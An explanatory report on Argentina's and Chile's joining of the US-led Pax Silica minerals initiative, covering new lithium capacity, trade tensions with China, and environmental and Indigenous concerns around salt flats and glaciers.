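The corridor could still increase supply to Pax Silica members without any contract, if somebody builds the railways and lower transport costs make more mines profitable. Even with better transport, Argentina is very unlikely to be one of the ten largest copper producers by 2030, although Edstrom and Reuters both repeat a forecast that it could be. The tenth-largest producer mines around 700,000 tonnes a year, and Argentina's first big copper mines will open around 2030 at the earliest.

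### Two lithium openings in October

Rio Tinto marked the opening of two lithium projects on 29 October, after investing about $1.4 billion in them (Jamasmie, *Rio opens $1.4B lithium projects in Argentina*, 2026). Together they add 25,000 tonnes of capacity a year (Canadian Mining Journal, *Rio Tinto pumps $1.4B into lithium projects in Argentina*, 2026). The two are probably Sal de Vida and an expansion of Fénix, whose planned capacities of 15,000 and 10,000 tonnes add up to that figure.

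The new capacity equals about 12 percent of what Argentina had in 2025. This is the most tangible addition to supply since the accession, but Pax Silica can't have caused it. Lithium plants take years to build, so the decisions behind both projects must predate the initiative.

### Did Chile make any new commitments?

Chile's new international texts on minerals since June include the treaty relaunch and the four-country declaration. Chile probably also signed a September joint declaration of the Shield of the Americas, a US-led security initiative, since the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa covered it as part of the country's relations with the United States. The signers want to explore ways to review investments, protect critical mineral supply chains and promote rules for suppliers of digital infrastructure, according to Cooperativa's *Escudo de las Américas va más allá de la seguridad*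 (2026).

The September text's commitment on investment screening repeats one Chile had already made in the Pax Silica Declaration, and it adds nothing on supply. It is also weak, because a government could "explore" screening for years without blocking a Chinese purchase.

It is harder to tell whether Chilean companies have promised more copper or lithium to buyers in Pax Silica countries. Mining companies sell much of their copper to smelters and traders under private contracts that they don't usually announce. A Japanese smelter could have arranged to buy more Chilean concentrate for 2027 without anybody outside the industry knowing. Trade data would eventually show the increase, but not whether Pax Silica contributed to it.

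The US stockpile is another possible buyer. In September, The Northern Miner reported that Glencore would help build the stockpile with $500 million of government financing. Glencore owns 44 percent of Collahuasi, one of Chile's largest copper mines, so it could in principle supply Chilean copper, but it also trades many other minerals from other countries.

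## What do critics in Argentina and Chile object to, and how do supporters answer?

Critics object that Argentina and Chile may remain sellers of raw materials, that siding with Washington could damage their trade with China, and that faster mining will harm water, glaciers and Indigenous communities. Supporters answer that membership brings investment and influence, and that neither country has to give up its Chinese customers. Of these concerns, environmental harm is the best documented, but most of it began long before Pax Silica.

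### Will they only sell raw materials?

Federico Vaccarezza, the economist who asked whether Argentina would supply only raw materials or also develop a knowledge economy, does not oppose joining. He told Pollio that a chance to enter the global technology chain "rarely presents itself this way" to Argentina. He thinks countries like Argentina could have caught up with richer ones in the 1960s by building up manufacturing, but today they are behind mainly in technology. Copper and lithium mines alone would not close that gap.

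Argentina already has a technology sector to build on. It exported $10 billion of knowledge-based services, such as software, in the year to March 2026, according to the industry association Argencon. Its mineral exports were $6.06 billion in 2025. If service exports kept growing at their latest rate of 11.7 percent a year, they would reach about $27 billion by 2035, while the mining secretary projects $41 billion for minerals. So Argentina could become more dependent on minerals even if its technology sector does well.

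In Chile, the mining engineer Manuel Reyes Jara made a sharper version of the argument before the accession. He warned that without more local processing, Chile could become a mere "enclave extractivo", a place that foreign companies mine without developing the economy around it. His solution is awkward for Pax Silica because it relies on Chinese companies. In *Entrevista* (2026), an interview with the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, he called for them to build advanced lithium processing plants in Chile instead of just importing its lithium carbonate.

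Argentina's foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, said the initiative would let the country take part in efforts to secure investment, build infrastructure and "create incentives at every level" of the AI supply chain. In Chile, Alejandro Amigo of the think tank AthenaLab broadly supports joining. He writes in *Dependencia consciente* (2026) that Chile used to supply copper and lithium without any role in the more valuable parts of the chain, and that it has now joined a group that should, in theory, have a say in who gets access to the technology.

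Amigo doubts that this say is worth much yet. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exception for allies. Amigo writes that the order came days after Pax Silica's enlargement. It came two weeks before, but the suspension lasted until 1 July and so was still in force when Chile joined. Amigo proposes that members demand advance notice of such suspensions and that Chile negotiate guaranteed access with Washington. He also wants Chile to host data centers that run on renewable power, which would give it a role in AI beyond mining.

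### What do the signed texts offer on processing?

Supporters can point out that the Pax Silica Declaration encourages partnerships in refining and processing, and that Argentina's trade agreement with the United States covers American investment in both. Critics can answer that none of the published texts names a plant or commits money to build one. US tariffs also discourage local manufacturing, despite the governments' statements about adding value, because they apply to copper rod and wire but not to cathodes.

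Argentina's own legislation may matter more than Pax Silica. Shortly before the accession, the lower house approved the "Super RIGI", officially the Incentive Regime for Large Investments in New Industries, which is meant to attract industries that Argentina doesn't have yet. Most of the mining projects applied under the original RIGI.

### How much would more processing be worth?

Chile currently loses little by exporting copper concentrate instead of smelting it at home. A tonne of Chilean concentrate contains about $3,600 worth of copper at the price Cochilco expects for 2026. With the standard smelting charge at zero, the mining company keeps nearly all of that value, while a Chilean smelter loses money on every tonne. Smelters would not make Chile richer right now, though it might still want them for the jobs or to depend less on China.

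The objection is more convincing for lithium. A kilowatt-hour of battery storage needs about 0.6 kilograms of lithium carbonate, which costs $9 at the average price CAEM expects for 2026. Assuming a finished battery cell sells for $50 per kilowatt-hour, lithium accounts for 18 percent of the price. The other $41 has to cover the other materials, the factory and the workers, as well as any profit. Argentina and Chile would also have to compete with Chinese manufacturers that have nearby suppliers and much more experience.

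Mining researcher Gonzalo Delgado argues in *Unity can prevent a new boom-bust minerals cycle in Latin America* that governments' ability to enforce rules and turn mining income into lasting benefits matters most. He is less concerned with how far up the chain a country gets. In earlier booms, he writes, Latin American economies often grew without building stronger institutions, and mining regions were left with inequality and conflict when prices fell. He wants the countries to work together but admits that this is hard while they compete for the same investors. The declaration that Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Peru signed in August is a small step toward cooperation.

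### Could joining damage trade with China?

Within a week of the signing, Chilean commentators were asking what their country might give up by joining. Matías Aránguiz, a law professor at the Catholic University of Chile, titled his 2 July column in the newspaper Diario Financiero *Pax Silica: el precio de entrar en la paz*, or "the price of entering the peace".

No Latin American country sends a larger share of its exports to China than Chile does. In Americas Quarterly's *How Chile Can Turn U.S.-China Rivalry into Negotiating Power*, Andrés Villar, a former director of strategic planning at Chile's foreign ministry, argues that Chile will have less room to negotiate with Beijing if it aligns itself too closely with Washington. Political scientist Francisco Urdinez told Carrizo (2026), in *Francisco Urdinez y el equilibrio de las relaciones con China y EE.UU*, that the "perfect scenario"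 Chile had enjoyed for 25 years had already ended.

There is plenty of evidence that Washington is pressuring Chile, though mostly over issues other than minerals. The main dispute is about the undersea cable to Hong Kong, over which the United States revoked Chilean officials' visas in February. In November, Gilberto Aranda, an academic at the University of Chile, predicted that the government would put the cable on hold to avoid upsetting Washington, according to El Mostrador's *Gilberto Aranda* (2026). In October, the US ambassador, Brandon Judd, caused another row by making American technical support conditional on Chile's alignment with US interests, according to Ferrada's *En plenas fricciones con EEUU* (2026).

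Joining Pax Silica has not protected Chile from US tariffs either. A 12.5 percent tariff covers 943 Chilean products, according to Legis1's *China Moves in On Trade Ties With Chile Rankling the U.S.* (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service report. The tariffs have made some members of President Kast's government doubt that the United States is a reliable partner. The issue was still unresolved in mid-October.

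### How do the two governments describe their freedom to trade?

Chile's foreign minister, Francisco Pérez Mackenna, says the country can work with both the United States and China. In a July television interview quoted by Americas Quarterly, he said the United States was probably Chile's main strategic partner, but called China "a tremendous partner" too. He made an official visit to China the following month. In September, when critics complained about Chile joining the Shield of the Americas, the US-led security initiative, the public works minister replied that relations with China were going well, according to BioBioChile's *Ministro del MOP afirma que relación con China "va bien"* (2026).

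The Declaration's wording supports them, since it does not restrict sales to anyone. Amigo also thinks Chile does not have to choose permanently between the two countries. He recommends that Chile consider Chinese AI models if they meet strict security and data protection standards.

Argentina's government has tied itself more openly to Washington. Quirno said that joining "reinforces the strategic relationship" with the United States. *Otra más* (2026), a more critical article in the Rosario newspaper El Ciudadano, describes the accession as another step in President Milei's alignment with US foreign policy. But Milei has been more pragmatic about trade than about diplomacy. He campaigned in 2023 on a promise not to deal with communist governments, but a year later he called China a very interesting trading partner. Argentina's central bank also has a currency swap line with China worth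 about $18 billion, which gives the country a financial reason to keep relations civil.

For Argentina, the February trade agreement threatens this freedom more than Pax Silica does. If the agreement takes effect, Argentina will have to match some American trade measures "when appropriate", and those could well target China. Argentina could argue that a particular measure was not appropriate, but would then risk a dispute with Washington.

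### How has China reacted?

There is no known official Chinese reaction to either country's accession to Pax Silica. China's ambassador in Santiago, Niu Qingbao, has instead commented on US policy more broadly and on the Shield of the Americas.

In August, Niu asked Chile to "resist" interference that limits international trade and criticized countries that use national security as an excuse for tariffs, according to Cooperativa's *Embajador chino pidió que Chile "resista" injerencias que limitan el comercio internacional* (2026). He did not name the United States. He was more conciliatory in September, when he spoke at a reception that Judd attended but left early. He said China had never asked Chile to take sides, according to CNN Chile's *Nunca le hemos exigido a Chile tomar partido* (2026). He told a Chilean magazine that Chile was free to join any organization, but that third parties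 should not influence its relationship with China. Asked whether the Shield could become a problem, he said it depended.

That leaves room for retaliation, but copper would be an odd first target. Chile supplies roughly a third of China's imported copper concentrate, and Chinese smelters are already short of it. Villar similarly notes that China kept buying Australian iron ore throughout the two countries' trade dispute in 2020. The example is only partly reassuring, because China did stop buying Australian copper concentrate, which was a much smaller part of its supply, and put heavy tariffs on Australian wine. Chilean cherries might be a similar target, since about nine-tenths of Chile's cherry exports go to China and Chinese consumers could do without them.

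China could also slow business deals. Its competition authority still hasn't approved the lithium venture between Enami and Rio Tinto, but no evidence links the delay to Pax Silica.

Chile has some leverage over the United States too. According to Legis1, the United States imports 57 percent of the refined copper it uses, and 68 percent of those imports come from Chile. Chile therefore supplies about 39 percent of American refined copper consumption. Villar thinks Chile should use its position to get better investment terms, technology and more local processing. He also favors a clear, limited system for screening foreign investments, so that the government does not change its criteria whenever a foreign power complains.

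### What does José Aylwin expect to happen to the salt flats?

José Aylwin, a lawyer at the Chilean human rights group Observatorio Ciudadano, fears that American demand for lithium will make existing harm to Indigenous communities worse. His argument, which Aylwin (2026), in *La presión de Washington por los minerales críticos*, published on 30 October, has four steps:

1. The United States wants to secure critical minerals against China, now more for defense than for the energy transition.
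2. Lithium from the high Andean salt flats is one of the minerals it wants.
3. Lithium mining there has already violated Indigenous peoples' rights.
4. More pressure to mine will therefore lead to more violations.

Aylwin mainly criticizes a declaration on "sovereignty" in the hemisphere that the United States and 14 other countries, including Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, signed on 22 September. He says it builds on Pax Silica and the Shield of the Americas. He points out that its list of topics starts with economic cooperation, investment screening and mineral supply chains, although Chile's government presented it as a defense against drug gangs.

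Ezio Costa Cordella, another Chilean lawyer, is worried for the people who oppose mining projects. In *Escudo de las Américas, minerales críticos y el riesgo para la defensa*, he writes that Chileans are now treated as a nuisance to a foreign government's interests, and that this will test the country's institutions.

The evidence for Aylwin's third step is strong, but the fourth is the weak point because the September declaration sets no production target. Chile could sell lithium to American or Japanese companies instead of Chinese ones without pumping more brine. The harm would increase only if American demand or finance led to new plants or larger production permits.

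### The Salar de Atacama

University of Chile researchers reported in 2024 that the Salar de Atacama, where SQM and Albemarle produce Chile's lithium, is sinking by 1 to 2 centimeters a year because of brine extraction, and that groundwater levels there had fallen by more than 10 meters in 15 years. Aylwin cites both figures in Debates Indígenas' *A Just Energy Transition?* and links the falling water levels to the loss of lagoons and of plants on land that communities use for farming and grazing.

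The ground sinks because the brine between grains of salt and sediment helps hold them apart, and the grains settle closer together when the companies pump it out faster than nature replaces it. A drop of a few centimeters hardly matters in an almost empty desert, but it shows that the companies are removing brine faster than the salt flat can recover.

Fresh water from the mountains meets the brine at the edge of the salt flat and feeds lagoons and wetlands there. If the brine level falls, some of that fresh water can drain toward the center. Lithium companies often point out, correctly, that nobody can drink the brine or water crops with it, but that doesn't rule out the loss of fresh water.

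Copper mines also contributed by pumping fresh water from the basin for decades. In 2022 the Chilean state sued the Escondida and Zaldívar copper mines, together with Albemarle, over damage to an aquifer in the southern part of the basin. Escondida had switched to desalinated seawater by then.

SQM promised in 2020 to halve its brine extraction by 2030. Its joint venture with Codelco also plans to produce about as much lithium as all of Chile did in 2025, so it will have to recover much more lithium from each liter of brine. New extraction methods could make this possible, but the companies have yet to prove them at that scale in the Atacama.

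### Were Indigenous communities consulted?

Argentina, Bolivia and Chile have all ratified an International Labour Organization convention that requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith about projects that could affect them. More than 200 Indigenous communities live around the three countries' salt flats. Aylwin says that the governments have not consulted them as required about lithium, apart from a few recent cases in Argentina and Chile. Even in those cases, the consultations covered only parts of the projects and a few of the communities.

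Companies can point to agreements that share some of the money with local communities. In 2016, Albemarle's Chilean business agreed to give the Lickanantay people of the Atacama a share of the benefits. Two years later, SQM promised annual payments to local communities as part of its contract with the state agency Corfo. But the Council of Atacameño Peoples challenged that contract because the state had not consulted the communities before signing it.

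In its 2023 lithium strategy, Chile promised stronger consultation and a network of protected salt flats. UKERC, a British energy research center, sees the less developed Maricunga salt flat as a test of whether Chile can avoid repeating the damage in the Atacama. In Argentina, the conflict is spreading to Salinas Grandes and Laguna de Guayatayoc, where companies hope to open new projects.

### Glaciers and faster permits

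Argentina's big copper projects raise a different problem because they are high in the Andes. Argentina's 2010 glacier law bans mining on glaciers and in the surrounding periglacial areas, where frozen ground can store water and release it into rivers in dry months.

In December 2025, Milei's government sent Congress a bill to weaken these protections, and the Senate passed it in February 2026. The bill gives the provinces more power to decide which periglacial areas to protect, based on whether those areas supply a significant amount of water. The government and the mining provinces argue that the 2010 law is too vague and blocks projects on frozen ground that supplies little or no water. Opponents answer that rivers cross provincial borders, so one province could approve a mine that puts another's water at risk.

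Chile has debated a glacier law for about 20 years without passing one, although large projects that affect glaciers need an environmental assessment. A 2025 law keeps that assessment but speeds up many other permits and lets companies replace some low-risk ones with a sworn statement. If vague criteria and duplicated work cause most of the delays, as the mining ministry believes, the government could save a lot of time without weakening environmental protection. But officials could also save time by checking less carefully.

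### How much of this harm comes from Pax Silica?

Very little so far. The main causes of the harm, and most of the changes that critics fear, predate the accession:

| Development | When it began | Connection to Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Brine pumping in the Salar de Atacama | 1980s | None |
| Argentina's lithium expansion | 1997, faster since 2023 | None known |
| Chile's faster permits | Law passed in 2025 | None known |
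| Argentina's glacier bill | December 2025 | None known |
| Simpler permits under Argentina's US minerals framework | February 2026 | Separate agreement with a similar aim |
| New mines or plants with money from the Pax Silica Fund | None known | Would be direct |

Pressure for new lithium permits was already constant and growing in January 2025, according to *Boletin N° 2 litio y derechos humanos* (Paterlini and del Pino, 2025), which attributed it to Chinese and European interests as well as American ones. If Argentina and Chile had stayed out of Pax Silica, Chinese companies and carmakers would still have wanted their lithium.

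AI also accounts for only a small part of the demand. Four-hour batteries for 10 gigawatts of data centers would contain lithium equal to about 6 percent of what Argentina and Chile produced in 2025.

The environmental risk grows if Pax Silica works as its supporters hope. A cheap loan or a guaranteed price could make an otherwise unprofitable salt-flat project worth building, and Pax Silica would then be partly responsible for the extra brine pumping. The Declaration contains no environmental standards or consultation requirements for such a project, so local communities would have to rely on Argentine and Chilean law.
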